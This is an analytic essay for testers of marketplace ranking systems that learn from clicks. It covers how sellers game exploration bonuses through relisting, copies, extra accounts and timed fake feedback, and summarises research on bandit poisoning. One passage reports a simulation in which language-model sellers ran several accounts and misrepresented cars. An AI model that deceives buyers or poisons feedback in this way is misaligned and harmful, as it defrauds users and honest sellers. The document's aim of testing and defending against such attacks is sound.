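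In search, this matters for an agent that browses on a user's behalf and gets credit for finding something new. An author could fill a page with content that changes on every visit, and an agent with a bonus for surprise would have an incentive to keep returning. This is an inference from experiments in mazes and other simulated environments. Neither Burda's team nor Caron's tested a search agent against an author who was trying to hold its attention. The threat also depends on the agent getting credit for surprise, so the tester should check its reward first.

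Ordinary UCB1-type rankers are safe from this problem because their bonus falls with every display, however erratic the clicks are. But they become vulnerable if the system treats each version of a changing page as a new item. The display count then never gets beyond one, so the page's author can in effect relist it without deleting anything.

A simple test is to give the system three pages: one that never changes, one that changes at random, and one that follows a pattern the system could learn. The bonus on all three should fall with repeated visits, fastest on the unchanging page. If the bonus stays high on the random page, it is rewarding noise.

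Unpredictable information can still be useful. Nobody can predict tomorrow's exchange rate, but a page that reports it is worth visiting every day. The search system should reward that visit for relevance, because the user needs the figure, rather than give it a bonus for being hard to predict.

### Closing the loop

The most direct remedy for relisting is to attach the bonus to the item rather than the listing. The system compares a new listing's photographs, text and product code with earlier ones, and a listing that matches inherits the old age and display count. The system will also match some new items by mistake, and these lose their trial. Suppose a site has 10,000 new listings a day, 500 of which are relisted items. A matcher that catches 90% of those and wrongly links 2% of the others will flag 640 listings, and 190 of them, about 30%, will be new items. The tester should also find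 out how small a change to a photograph is enough to avoid a match.

The system also has to recognize when a different product appears under an existing listing number. The coach on eRank's site describes sellers who take a sold-out listing with a good record and replace its photographs and description with those of a different product. She thinks the quality score most likely carries over, but advises against the practice because it annoys customers who had saved the original. If a system tracks only the listing number, a seller can give a product a good history it didn't earn.

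Another remedy is to make sellers repay the bonus when they delete a listing. This follows the theorem closely, because Lu and colleagues require the potential to be zero in any state where the game ends, and a listing's game ends when it is deleted. A system could subtract the extra displays from the seller's next trial, or the marketplace could hold a deposit and return it once the listing has stayed up for, say, 90 days. The deposit would have to be about $20 to cover the bonus in the example, so a potter with 100 mugs would tie up $2,000. Repayment also punishes sellers whose mugs failed despite a good-faith effort, and it may discourage the experiments that the bonus was supposed to encourage. Sellers can escape the subtraction, though not the deposit, by opening a new account. The rule also needs an exception for one-off pieces that are removed because they sold.

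If the bonus rewards surprise, the remedy is to reward information gain instead. This takes more computation, because the system has to track how uncertain it is as well as what it predicts. Caron and colleagues discuss approximations, one of which trains several models and uses their disagreement. A bonus for information gain can still be collected without end, because the proof assumes a fixed environment that the learner gradually comes to know, and a page's author can keep changing the environment. For example, a page that describes a new fictional product every day would teach the agent something each time, but nothing that anyone needs. Capping the total bonus per site would limit the loss, but the system would then neglect sites that really do publish something new every day.

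A cruder option is to shrink the weight of the bonus over time for everything. That may suit a learner in a fixed maze, but on a marketplace it would penalize newer listings, since new mugs appear every day and each is as unknown as the first ones were.

### Trial windows with a quality bar

A designer can reconsider what the bonus should reward instead of how to stop people from collecting it twice. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, models creators who decide how much effort to put into a work before they release it. The platform guarantees each newcomer a fixed number of displays and announces how many successes, such as clicks or completed views, the newcomer needs. Those who reach that number graduate to wider exposure and may also receive a one-time bounty, while the rest drop out.

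Without guarantees or bounties, the creator's payoff in the model is

payoff = α·μ·(m + H·P(μ)) − c(μ)

Here μ is the quality of the work, measured as the chance that a random user likes it, and c(μ) is the cost of making it that good. The creator keeps a share α of the revenue. The system guarantees the work m early displays and gives it H more if it graduates, which happens with probability P(μ). Effort is worthwhile mostly because of the slope of P, which is how much a little extra quality raises the chance of graduating. Nguyen concludes that the bar should be set so that graduating is neither rare nor automatic, and that the platform should give the guaranteed displays as early as possible. Raising the bar without guaranteeing exposure often weakens the incentive, because graduating becomes rarer without becoming more informative.

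Such a bar can pass most good items and few bad ones. Suppose the trial lasts 100 displays and an item needs at least 3 sales to pass. A mug that sells to 5 in 100 shoppers passes 88% of the time. One that sells to 1 in 100 passes 8% of the time, and one that sells to 1 in 200 passes 1.4% of the time.

This filter works well only if each mug gets one attempt. If the seller of the worst mug can relist it, 50 attempts give an even chance of passing at least once, and at $0.20 each they cost $10. The mug that sells to 1 in 100 has slightly better odds after only about ten attempts. The quality bar therefore depends on lasting identity and can't replace it. Early displays make the problem worse, because a seller who gets the whole trial in two days can start the next one on the third.

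Nguyen's model leaves this out. Creators in the model face the decision at their entry date, and Nguyen assumes in a footnote that the platform measures outcomes itself, which rules out direct manipulation. According to the paper, its advice still holds under modest integrity risks. But the results are about getting real quality from people who respond to incentives, and they don't show that a system is protected against bought clicks or second attempts. A bounty in particular increases the risk, because it pays cash to anyone who meets the threshold, even by cheating.

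### Cheap content in the trial pool

Trial exposure is limited because users will tolerate only so many untested items. The more new items arrive, the less exposure each can get, and AI has made many kinds of item easy to produce. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes a wave of explainer videos in September 2026 that people made by having a language model write a program to draw every frame. Zou's team used to spend five days on a five-minute science video. It now makes three to five a day, or twenty if nobody checks the quality.

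If the number of new items grows tenfold, the platform can keep the total number of trial displays fixed and give each item a tenth as many. In the example above, each mug would then get 10 displays instead of 100, and a single sale would be enough to clear the 3% bar. The good mug would pass 40% of the time and the worst one 5%, making the good mug only about 8 times as likely to pass, compared with over 60 times with 100 displays. Alternatively, the platform can keep each trial the same length and give untested items ten times as many displays in total. If untested items previously took up 10% of what users saw, they would now take up all of it.

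Dilution lowers the share of good items among those that pass a trial, even if trials stay equally accurate. Zou and Xu suppose that 90% of good items pass and 10% of mediocre ones do. If 5% of new items are good, about 30% of those that pass are good. If only 0.05% of new items are good, fewer than 0.5% of those that pass are.

They combine the two effects in a toy model with three rounds of trials, which show each item to 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers. If new content grows tenfold while the number of good items stays fixed, only about 12% of the items that reach the last round are good. If the added content is just good enough to meet the trial's metrics, the share falls to about 7% when new content only triples, so gaming does more harm than volume in this model.

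Zou and Xu say these figures are illustrations. They make videos for a living, the platforms have published no counts, and the hundredfold growth at the extreme of their model is based on what one team can produce. When they varied one assumption at a time, the volume at which good items fell below half of the top round ranged from about 3 to about 40 times the original. The model also gives every new item an equal trial. Google and Alibaba allot trials by predicted success, which should make the budget go further than it does in the model, though a producer who knows what the predictor favors can aim for that too.

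Low production costs also undermine the remedies for relisting. A matcher looks for the same mug under a new number, but a seller with a language model and an image generator can post a slightly different mug each time, which really is a new item. Bounties attract the same kind of producer. An item with a 1.4% chance of passing earns 14 cents on average from a $10 bounty. That isn't enough to justify spending five days on a video, but a producer whose videos cost a few cents each could make a living from it.

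Some platforms have responded by limiting entry. Zou and Xu cite Amazon's publishing service, which in 2023 restricted each account to three new books a day. Such a cap limits the number of trials one account can get, whether its items are copies, variations or new work. It also holds back an honest potter with a whole kiln-load of mugs to list. It restrains a mass producer only if opening another account costs more than the extra trials are worth.

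## Testing whether copies pay

A seller can get several exploration bonuses at once by posting the same mug ten times on the first day, instead of waiting for the first bonus to run out and then relisting. If the system keeps a separate display count for each listing, it treats the ten listings as ten unknown items and gives each one its own trial. This tactic, called replication, works because the system grants exploration per item, not per seller.

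Random exploration has a mild form of the weakness. Suppose five sellers have one listing each and the system sends 10% of displays to a random listing, so each seller gets 2% of displays this way. If one seller posts ten copies in place of its single listing, the site has fourteen listings and that seller's share of displays from exploration rises to about 7%. Unlike with UCB1, this share can't rise above 10% however many copies the seller posts, because the other displays go to the item with the best average.

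### What a copy earns under UCB1

In the model of Shin and colleagues, each owner has one or more items, and each item has a fixed chance of success, such as a click. Before the system starts, each owner decides how many copies of each item to register, and may leave items out. A copy has the same chance of success as the original. The system then learns over T displays, and owners can't change anything during that time. Each owner earns a fixed share of its items' successes. The system is told who owns each listing but not which listings are copies.

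Shin and colleagues proved that under UCB1, whatever an owner has registered and whatever the other owners do, some larger number of copies gives that owner a strictly higher expected payoff. No finite number of copies is therefore a best response. An owner can work this out without knowing how good its items are or anything about its rivals.

The proof compares two runs of the system, one with an extra copy and one without, in which each original item gets the same random outcomes. In the run with the copy, UCB1 displays the original items in the same order as before, with displays of the copy in between. If the copy gets 100 displays, the last 100 displays in the original sequence are lost. The copy's owner loses at most those 100, so it can't end up with fewer displays overall, and it gains if any of them would have gone to a rival. The published proof doesn't address the fact that UCB1's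 bonus depends on the total number of displays, including the copy's, so the order of the original items can shift slightly. The shift should be small, because the total affects the bonus only through its logarithm.

The size of the gain follows from UCB1's formula. The rule keeps returning to a poor item until the item's bonus, √(2 ln T / n), has shrunk to about the gap between that item and the best one. Solving for n gives

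displays of a poor item ≈ 2 ln T / gap²

For an item 0.4 below the best and T = 100,000, the formula gives about 144 displays. Ten copies would take about 1,440, and a thousand would need 144,000, more than the horizon. The formula is an approximation that ignores luck and the best item's own bonus, and it fails when copies crowd out everything else.

A slightly finer estimate assumes that all items end with the same index. The table applies it to an owner whose item has a 0.5 chance of success, competing against four other owners whose items have chances of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

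| Copies of the 0.5 item | Displays for its owner | Successes lost to users in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,330 | 880 |
| 100 | 13,300 | 5,600 |
| 1,000 | 96,000 | 38,600 |

The owner of the best item has much less to gain from copying it. The item already receives about 97% of the displays without copies, so copies mostly compete with the original. Under UCB1, the owners whose items users want least therefore have the strongest reason to make copies.

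### Choosing the owner before the item

Shin and colleagues looked for a replication-proof rule, meaning one under which no owner gains by registering copies. The simplest such rule picks an owner at random for each display, with equal chances, so copies can't change an owner's chance of being picked. Any learning rule can then choose among that owner's items.

But this rule never stops sending most of its traffic to weaker owners. With the five owners above, its loss grows in proportion to time, averaging 0.2 successes per display, or 20,000 over 100,000 displays. That total is about fifty times what UCB1 loses when nobody copies, but about half of what UCB1 loses when the weakest owner registers 1,000 copies.

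Hierarchical UCB, or H-UCB, also picks the owner first but learns which owners are good. It calculates two indexes:

owner index = average result of the owner's items + √(2 ln t / N)

item index = average result of the item + √(2 ln N / n)

t is the total number of displays, N is the owner's share of them and n is the item's share, all as counts. The system picks the owner with the highest owner index, and then that owner's item with the highest item index. An owner with 1,000 listings gets the same owner bonus as an owner with one. Copying the best item leaves the owner's average unchanged, while copying a weaker item lowers the average, so the system picks the owner less often. Shin and colleagues proved that H-UCB is replication-proof when owners know which of their items is best.

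If every owner then registers only its best item, the regret is at most

8 ln T · Σ(1/Δ) + 4.3 · ΣΔ

where Δ is the gap between a weaker owner's best item and the best item overall, and the sums run over the weaker owners. For the five owners, the limit is about 1,920 successes over 100,000 displays. It grows with the number of owners, whereas UCB1's grows with the number of listings.

The guarantee allows ties, so an owner who copies its best item under H-UCB neither gains nor loses, and might do so out of habit. Shin and colleagues suggest a tiny registration fee to make copying a slight loss.

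A more serious drawback is that an owner who knows how good its items are has a reason to withdraw all but the best one, because the others lower its average. This is harmless in a model where one item is best for everybody, but on a marketplace it could lead a potter whose mugs sell well to take down her bowls, even though some shoppers want bowls. H-UCB also gives a shop with a hundred distinct mugs no more owner-level exploration than a shop with one.

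Some owners will copy even when it doesn't benefit them. Robust Hierarchical UCB (RH-UCB), which is meant for these owners, changes H-UCB in two ways. It draws a random sample of at most L · ln T listings from each owner and ignores the rest. It also replaces 2 ln t in the owner index with √t · ln t, which makes it explore each owner for much longer. If at least a share c of each owner's listings are copies of its best item, and L is at least 1/c, the sample misses that item with a probability of at most 1/T. For example, if c is 10% and T is 100,000, a sample of 115 listings is enough.

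RH-UCB is also replication-proof, and its regret grows no faster than √T · ln T, even if some owners register unlimited copies. But the constants in this bound are large. A single owner with a gap of 0.1 adds at least 400 · √T · ln T to it, which is about 1.5 million at T = 100,000. The bound is informative only after tens of millions of displays.

The longer exploration also reduces successes when nobody copies. By the same rough method as in the table, RH-UCB would give the best of the five owners only about 43% of 100,000 displays and lose about 11,600 successes. That is better than picking owners at random, but far worse than UCB1 on an honest site.

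### How the rules did in simulations

Shin and colleagues compared UCB1, H-UCB and RH-UCB with a simpler remedy, S-UCB, which draws a random sample from all listings regardless of owner and runs UCB1 on the sample. They began with five owners who each had one item, and the items' success rates ranged from 0.5 to 0.9.

When only the 0.5 owner copied its item, its revenue rose almost linearly with the number of copies under UCB1, also rose under S-UCB, and stayed flat under H-UCB and RH-UCB. The 0.9 owner also gained from copying under UCB1 and S-UCB, but less. With 1,000 copies of the 0.5 item, users lost the most under UCB1 and S-UCB and the least under H-UCB. H-UCB still beat RH-UCB when every owner except the best one registered 1,000 copies.

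The result changed in the last experiment, where the best owner copied too. Each owner had its best item and two weak ones, with success rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 owners registered each of their items 1,000 times. The 0.8 and 0.9 owners registered their best item 10 times and each weak item 100 times. RH-UCB found the best owner and its best item. H-UCB's regret grew almost in proportion to time and was higher than S-UCB's.

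This happens because the 0.9 owner had 210 listings, 200 of them weak. H-UCB tries each of an owner's listings once before repeating any, so this owner's average is about 0.19 after the first pass. The 0.5 owner, with equal numbers of all three items, averages about 0.27. H-UCB therefore ranks the best owner below the worst one, and then gives the best owner too few displays to find its ten good listings.

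Shin and colleagues concede that their setups may favor the hierarchical rules. The owners in these setups all have the same weak items and differ only in their best one, so sorting listings by owner is unusually informative. A shop that sells one popular mug among many unpopular items is harder to judge. A tester can compare H-UCB and RH-UCB on the site's own data, and it is important to check whether the owners of good items also flood the site with weak ones.

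### When owners don't know which item is good

The guarantee for H-UCB assumes that owners know the quality of their items, but a potter, for example, usually has only a rough idea of how a new mug will sell. In *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents*, Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi (2025) study owners who know the odds of producing a good item but not which of their items are good. They prove that under H-UCB such an owner can gain from copying an item, whatever the number of owners.

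The counterexample has a single owner with two new items. Each is equally likely to be a hit that everyone clicks on or a dud that nobody clicks on. If both are hits or both are duds, copying one makes no difference. If there is one of each, an owner who copies one at random has an even chance of copying the hit. Under the standard UCB1 formula, the first seven displays bring the following clicks.

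| Listings | Clicks in seven displays |
|---|---|
| One hit, one dud | 5 |
| Two copies of the hit, one dud | 6 |
| One hit, two copies of the dud | 5 |

Copying brings an average of 5.5 clicks, compared with 5 for the honest owner. Without a copy, UCB1 rechecks the dud on the seventh display. If there are two copies of the hit, it doesn't recheck the dud until the tenth display. If there are two copies of the dud, UCB1 wastes an extra display at the start but rechecks them only on the eighth and ninth displays, just after the period ends.

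The gain from copying depends on the number of displays. Over eight displays the copying owner breaks even, and over nine or ten it loses. H-UCB has the same flaw because it runs UCB1 within each owner's stock. The proof extends the result to several owners by setting a rival's quality so precisely that the slightly higher average gets the copying owner one more display. This disproves the general guarantee but doesn't show that copying benefits owners much on a real site. An owner would have to know when the learning stops, though a platform may reveal this by announcing the length of its trials.

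The paper also shows that, when there is only one owner, a rule is replication-proof if copying an item at random does not lower the regret on average and the rule does not depend on how the items are numbered. The first condition is also necessary. UCB1 breaks it because an owner can predict when UCB1 will return to a poor item.

The repair uses a cruder rule called explore-then-commit. The system displays every item a fixed number of times, then shows the one with the best average for the rest of the period. If the fixed number is high enough, the system almost never commits to the wrong item. Adding a copy then prevents almost no mistakes, and it makes the system give more displays to an item that may be bad.

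With several owners, the system first gives every owner a fixed number of displays and commits to the owner with the best average. It then discards what it has learned about individual items and starts again with only the winner's items. Because of this restart, the winner faces the same situation as a single owner, so the earlier proof applies. Regret grows roughly with the square root of T.

The fixed numbers are very high, though. Suppose the possible success rates are 0.1 apart, T is 100,000 and each of five owners has two items. The theorem then requires about 4,900 displays per item in each owner's trial, or about 49,000 in total. With three items per owner, the trials would need about 110,000 displays, which is more than T. The proof also assumes that the possible success rates form a discrete set, that the system knows the smallest difference between them, and that all of an owner's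 items have the same odds of being good. Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi show how to drop the need to know that difference when T is very large. They leave open whether a rule that keeps adapting could also be safe. Most sites would do better to measure how much owners gain from copying under H-UCB than to adopt this repair.

### Several accounts and reworded copies

All the hierarchical rules assume that each owner has one account. Shin, Lee and Ok defend this assumption by arguing that registering an owner requires something like a bank account or a social security number, which is much harder to copy than a listing. If an owner can open ten accounts anyway, H-UCB gives that owner ten owner bonuses, and copying becomes worthwhile again, as it is under UCB1.

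At the prices in the earlier examples, opening new accounts would be profitable if each one received a trial of 500 displays. Such a trial was worth $2 even for a mug that hardly sold, more than six times the $0.30 a seller would pay for a phone code ($0.10) and the listing ($0.20). *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) treats new identities as practically free in decentralised systems, where an account is just a cryptographic key.

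*Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for markets where software agents buy and sell, gives similar examples involving fake buyers. If a score counts how many different buyers have paid a seller, the seller can raise it with one tiny payment from each fake buyer. If the score counts only buyers who share a seller with the searcher, each fake buyer must make two tiny payments. Weighting those buyers by how much they spend makes the attack even cheaper, because one fake buyer can make a large payment that goes back to its owner.

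*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve seller accounts and twelve buyers, all run by language models. One dishonest seller controlled several accounts, wrote each account's listings in a different style and advertised poor cars as better ones. When an account's reputation fell too low, the seller replaced it with a new one that started with a good reputation. This seller took less than 5% of revenue with three accounts, but with nine of the twelve it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model played the buyers. The buyers thus resisted most of the fraud, but they also bought less, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. Buyers saw a random sample of listings, with no exploration bonus in the ranking, so the results concern the value of extra accounts in general.

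Rewording copies is less effective against H-UCB than against a duplicate detector. In the model of Shin, Lee and Ok, a copy is any listing with the same chance of success, whatever it looks like. Ten paraphrases of one article are ten copies, and so, more or less, are ten slightly different versions of a model that a developer enters on a leaderboard. H-UCB needs to identify only who posted the copies, not the copies themselves. A duplicate detector can work without knowing the owner, but it has to recognize the copies, and Shin, Lee and Ok warn that detection can be resource-intensive and make mistakes. A seller who posts one reworded listing from each of ten accounts may get past both defences.

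The best measurement of the effect of duplicate detection comes from a different field, payment for training data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) starts from the Shapley value, which pays each contributor the average amount its data adds to a model's performance. Contributors who submitted copies or near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times their honest payment. When the system grouped similar examples and paid each group as a single contributor, they earned 0.96 times their honest payment.

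Grouping fails when one person divides different items among several accounts, because none of the items match. Burnat and Davidson give an example in which two contributors' data is worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each receives 1/2. If the first contributor splits its data between two accounts and the model needs all three parts, each account receives 1/3 and the first contributor gets 2/3. Burnat and Davidson proved that no payment rule can exactly match the Shapley value of the accounts and also ensure that using extra accounts never increases a contributor's total payment. To stop such splits, the system needs evidence about the people behind the accounts, such as identity checks, shared payment details or similar behavior.

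A fee per account works well in their example because each extra account adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6 and the third only 1/12. But under UCB1, each of the first hundred copies adds about 133 displays, so a fee worth paying for the second copy is still worth paying for the hundredth.

Like the matcher for relisted items, a duplicate detector will miss some copies and flag some honest listings. Burnat and Davidson's experiments with images and text suggest that a similarity threshold chosen for one kind of data doesn't carry over to another. Grouping similar listings could also create a new attack in a search system. If all listings in a group share one exploration bonus, a rival can post look-alikes of a potter's new mug and use up its trial.

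Research on strategic sellers since 2021 has mostly dealt with manipulations other than copying. *COBRA* (2025), for instance, allows sellers to offer several variants of a product, but it protects against false descriptions and doesn't examine whether offering more variants benefits a seller. Shin, Lee and Ok left open what happens when owners can delete and re-register items while the algorithm is learning, which would combine copying with relisting.

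### The planted-copy test

A tester can directly measure the gain from copying by planting copies of an item on a test version of the site. This requires a simulator that sends searches to the real ranking code and uses a success rate set in advance to decide whether a simulated shopper clicks or buys. On the live site, the copies would waste shoppers' time, and the tester wouldn't know the item's true quality for certain.

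In the basic test, the tester registers one item once, then 10 times, then 100 times, and records the total displays its owner receives each time. Everything else stays the same, including the competing listings and the sequence of simulated shoppers. The tester repeats each run with many different shopper sequences to learn how much the total varies by chance.

The tester plots the owner's total displays against the number of copies, using logarithmic scales for both. If every copy collects its own bonus, displays grow almost tenfold with each step. For the five owners in the first table, UCB1 would give about 134, 1,330 and 13,300 displays, while H-UCB would give a flat line near 134. A line that rises and then levels off suggests that the site has a cap somewhere between the tested numbers of copies. Sellers will find that cap, so the tester should find it too.

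The tester then repeats the test with the same numbers of copies in four forms.

| Copies planted | What a rising line indicates |
|---|---|
| Identical, one account | The bonus goes to each listing, and no duplicate check stops it |
| Reworded, one account | The site depends on recognizing copies, and rewording gets past it |
| Identical, separate accounts | The limit applies to each account, and no check across accounts stops it |
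| Reworded, separate accounts | Only the price of accounts limits copying |

The last line will probably rise on most sites. Copying then pays only if the extra displays are worth more than they cost. If each extra copy brings 133 displays and a display is worth half a cent to the seller, a copy earns about $0.67. A $0.20 listing fee would not deter copying, but an identity check that costs the seller $5 per account would.

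The tester should plant a poor item, an average one and one that is the best on the site, because the incentive to copy depends on quality. Each test should record the users' regret alongside the owner's exposure. The most worrying result is a steep line for a poor item. The tester should also check the totals at several points during the run, since in the Bayesian counterexample a copy raises the owner's total over seven displays but lowers it over nine. At least one series should copy an item chosen at random from the owner's stock, because an owner who can't judge quality would have to choose that way.

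If the system picks owners first to deter copying, two more runs can show whether doing so causes other problems. In one, the owner of the best item registers ten copies of it and 200 weak listings, as in the experiment where H-UCB failed, and the tester checks whether the system still finds the good item. In the other, an honest shop registers a hundred different items. If most of them never get a proper trial, the method that stops copying also neglects the site's largest honest sellers.

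## Testing whether feedback can be distorted while the system is learning

Registering copies leaves shopper feedback accurate, but a seller can also gain exposure by falsifying that feedback, either by adding clicks to their own listing or by withholding them from somebody else's. A ranker that is still learning relies on few observations, so a little false feedback can change its ranking for a long time. How long depends mostly on whether the feedback makes an item look better or worse than it is. When a bad item looks good, the system shows it more and collects real data that expose the error, but it stops showing a good item that looks bad, so it collects no data to correct the error.

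### Why a bad start can last

Suppose a site offers two mugs. Shoppers click on the better mug 80% of the times they see it, and on the weaker one 60% of the time. Real click rates are much lower, but high ones keep the numbers in this example small. UCB1 has shown the better mug 100 times and recorded 80 clicks. A rival then starts running searches that bring up the better mug, but never clicks on it.

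| False displays without a click | Recorded click rate | UCB1 shows the mug again at about display |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 2,600 |
| 150 | 32% | 67,000 |
| 200 | 27% | 20,000,000 |

These estimates don't account for luck. UCB1 shows the mug again once the mug's exploration bonus covers the gap between its recorded rate and its competitor's. But an unseen item's bonus grows only with the square root of the logarithm of time, so the wait grows exponentially, roughly as e^(n·gap²/2), where n is the number of recorded displays. Until the mug returns, no real shopper can click on it and correct the record, and the potter may have closed her shop before display 20 million.

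The timing of false displays matters as much as their number. If the same 200 arrive after the mug has had 10,000 real displays, its recorded rate falls only to 78% and it keeps its lead.

### An outsider who can alter any result

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sits between the shoppers and the system. The attacker sees which item the system displayed and the result, and can change the result before the system records it. The attacker doesn't know the items' true quality. The paper measures the attacker's effort as the total size of the changes.

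They proved that such an attacker can make UCB, or epsilon-greedy with a falling epsilon, choose any item the attacker wants in nearly all of T displays, with the share of exceptions approaching zero as T grows. The total amount by which the attacker must change the feedback grows only with the logarithm of T. A hundredfold rise in traffic, from 100,000 displays to 10 million, increases that logarithm by 40%.

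In a simulation with two items, epsilon-greedy chose the worse one in 6 of 10,000 rounds without the attack and 9,994 with it. UCB chose the worse item in 156 of 10 million rounds without the attack and all but two with it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB, so that it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proved that an attacker can't do much better.

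*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) found that an attacker can also steer adversarial bandits, a separate family of learning rules, to a target item. These rules make no assumption about where rewards come from, but they are built to do well on the rewards they receive, and in this attack those rewards are false.

Ordinary sellers don't have this much power. Jun and colleagues point out that large systems handle displays, clicks and updates in separate modules, and that somebody could tamper with the data as it passes between them. That person would be an insider or an intruder on the servers. The attacker they model can also change a result by any amount, whereas a click either happens or doesn't.

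### Attacks on rankings that learn from clicks

Two papers from 2023 extended these attacks to systems that learn to rank lists from clicks, and tested them with simulated clicks. The attacker has to work within a click model, an assumption about how people read a list. In the position-based model, each position has a fixed chance of being seen by the shopper. In the cascade model, the shopper reads from the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops, so a list never gets more than one click.

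*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under both models, an attacker who can add and remove clicks needs to change a number of clicks that grows only in proportion to log T. Under the position-based model, the upper limit on that number also rises with the inverse square of the chance that a shopper looks at the last place in the list. If only half of shoppers look that far, the limit is four times as high as if everyone did. A third attack works on any ranking rule that would normally show weaker items only about log T times, even if the attacker doesn't know the rule, so keeping the formula secret offers little protection here.

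They tested the position-based attack over 100,000 rounds, once with 16 invented items in lists of eight and once with 100 films from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings, in lists of ten. It got the target into the list about as often as a cruder attack did, but needed 50% less distortion of the feedback on the invented items and 40% less on the films.

Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, set the attacker the harder goal of holding first place in the list. They consider attackers who can change the clicks (click poisoning) and attackers who can change the list that the shopper sees (list poisoning), for example through a malicious browser extension. List poisoning makes the system credit real clicks to the wrong items, and it works against any ranker that would otherwise settle on the best list.

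The paper's click attack targets BatchRank and TopRank, two rankers designed to work under many click models. Once BatchRank has enough evidence, it divides items into better and worse groups and always places the better group first. An attacker who controls the evidence before the split can therefore stop afterwards. With 50 items, the paper's formula requires the attacker to control the clicks for the first 9,200 of 100,000 rounds, or about 9%. In a run of 10 million rounds, the first 12,900 are enough, or about 0.13%, so the phrase "vanishing share" fits large sites much better than small ones.

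In simulations with 50 items and five places, Wang and colleagues found that list poisoning took almost 500 rounds to move the target to the top of TopRank's order, but around 60,000 against BatchRank.

Both teams limited the false clicks to ones the click model allows, so a check for impossible records, such as two clicks on one list under the cascade model, would not have caught them.

### An attacker who can only add records

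A rival with fake accounts can add records but can't change what real shoppers did. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with this limit. Each fake record must be within the normal range, such as a click or a one-star rating, but it can concern any item, whether or not the system has just shown it. In one version, the attacker can add only a few records at a time and has to wait between batches.

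Even with these limits, the attacker can make UCB choose the target nearly always, using a number of false records that grows logarithmically with T. The attack works through the mechanism in the table above, which Zeng and colleagues call suppression. They extend it to Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy.

In a test on MovieLens data, the UCB algorithm chose among ten films while an attacker promoted the least popular one. After a million records, the target had 99.68% of the selections. Each of the nine better films was displayed about 350 times before the false ratings arrived and never afterwards. When the experimenters added the same number of false ratings at random times, the target got only 0.02% of the selections. A tester who injects false feedback only at random times could therefore pass a system that is vulnerable to a well-timed attack.

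The proof requires the target's average score to be clearly above the lowest possible score, because false ratings can't push a competitor below that floor. This condition is easy to meet with film ratings but hard to meet on a marketplace where only a few shoppers in a hundred click. With the experiment's settings, the proof would cover a target that gets 3 clicks per 100 displays only after every competing item had been displayed at least 34,000 times. An attack might succeed sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

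Zeng and colleagues also assume a system that accepts every record and doesn't track which account it came from, so their results describe what happens to an undefended learning rule. They name filtering and account tracking as open problems.

### Why sellers who inflate their own results do less damage

These attacks seem to contradict Feng and colleagues' earlier finding that users' loss grows at most in proportion to the sellers' combined budget when sellers can alter only their own results.

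The finding can be checked with rough arithmetic. If a seller can add B false clicks, they raise the item's average clicks per display by B/n over n displays. The item keeps its undeserved place until this increase drops below the gap between its true quality and the best item's, after about B/gap displays. Users lose the gap on each of those displays, so their total loss is about B. With one hundred false clicks, users lose about one hundred real ones, whether the item is slightly worse than the best or much worse.

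The exact limit for UCB is looser. An item can get at most three displays more than the larger of 3B/gap and the number that ordinary learning might give it. Feng and colleagues proved that a seller's best strategy under UCB is to spend the whole budget at the item's first display, whatever the other sellers do. If every seller does this, the users' loss grows in proportion to the budget, so no better analysis could lower the limit substantially.

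The two findings are consistent because they concern attackers with different access. Jun and colleagues note that their attacker could also raise the target's results instead of lowering those of its competitors, but the total change required would then grow in proportion to T, because every display of the target brings in another real result that the attacker has to correct. A seller who can alter only their own item's results has to use this method, because the one that requires less change depends on access to a better item's record.

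Feng and colleagues' limit holds even when a single attacker controls the feedback on every item except the best one. The tester therefore has to find out whether anyone can lower the best item's record. On most marketplaces someone can, by running searches without clicking on it or by giving it one star.

### Misleading appeal and declining effort

Sellers can also distort feedback without faking any. A photograph that makes a printed mug look hand-painted attracts clicks from real shoppers, and filters for fake accounts won't remove those clicks.

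Such a photograph also gets around the limit for sellers who inflate their own results. That limit is useful only if the budget is small compared with the number of displays, and a misleading photograph isn't limited by a budget. It keeps attracting undeserved clicks however many times it is displayed. Suppose an honest photograph brings 8 clicks and 4 purchases that shoppers want to keep per 100 displays, while a misleading one brings 12 clicks and 3 such purchases. A system that learns from clicks will always prefer the misleading version, and more data will only make it more certain. Over 100,000 displays, the misleading version leads to 1,000 fewer purchases that shoppers want to keep than the honest one.

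A tester can take the items whose click rates rose most during their trials and check whether purchases that customers kept rose too. If they didn't, the click feedback may have been distorted.

A seller can also offer good quality during the trial and lower it afterwards. Suppose a mug sells to 5 shoppers in 100 over its first 1,000 displays. The potter then switches to cheaper clay, and sales fall to 2 in 100. A system that ranks by lifetime average will keep the mug above a steady competitor with 3 sales per 100 for another 2,000 displays. If the good period had lasted 10,000 displays, the mug would stay ahead for another 20,000.

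Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, analyse a related problem. Producers release new work in every period and decide how much effort to put into each piece. The platform learns from past quality who deserves recommending, and producers value future recommendations less than present ones. Under one standard learning rule, effort in equilibrium is at most

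effort ≤ (η · β / (1 − β))^(1/(c − 1))

when the end is far away and the platform rarely explores. Here η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly past work affects the next recommendation. β is the value of a recommendation one period later relative to one now, and c sets how steeply costs rise with effort. Learning rates usually fall with the square root of time. With β = 0.9, c = 2 and η = 1/√t, the limit on effort is 0.9 in period 100 and 0.09 in period 10,000.

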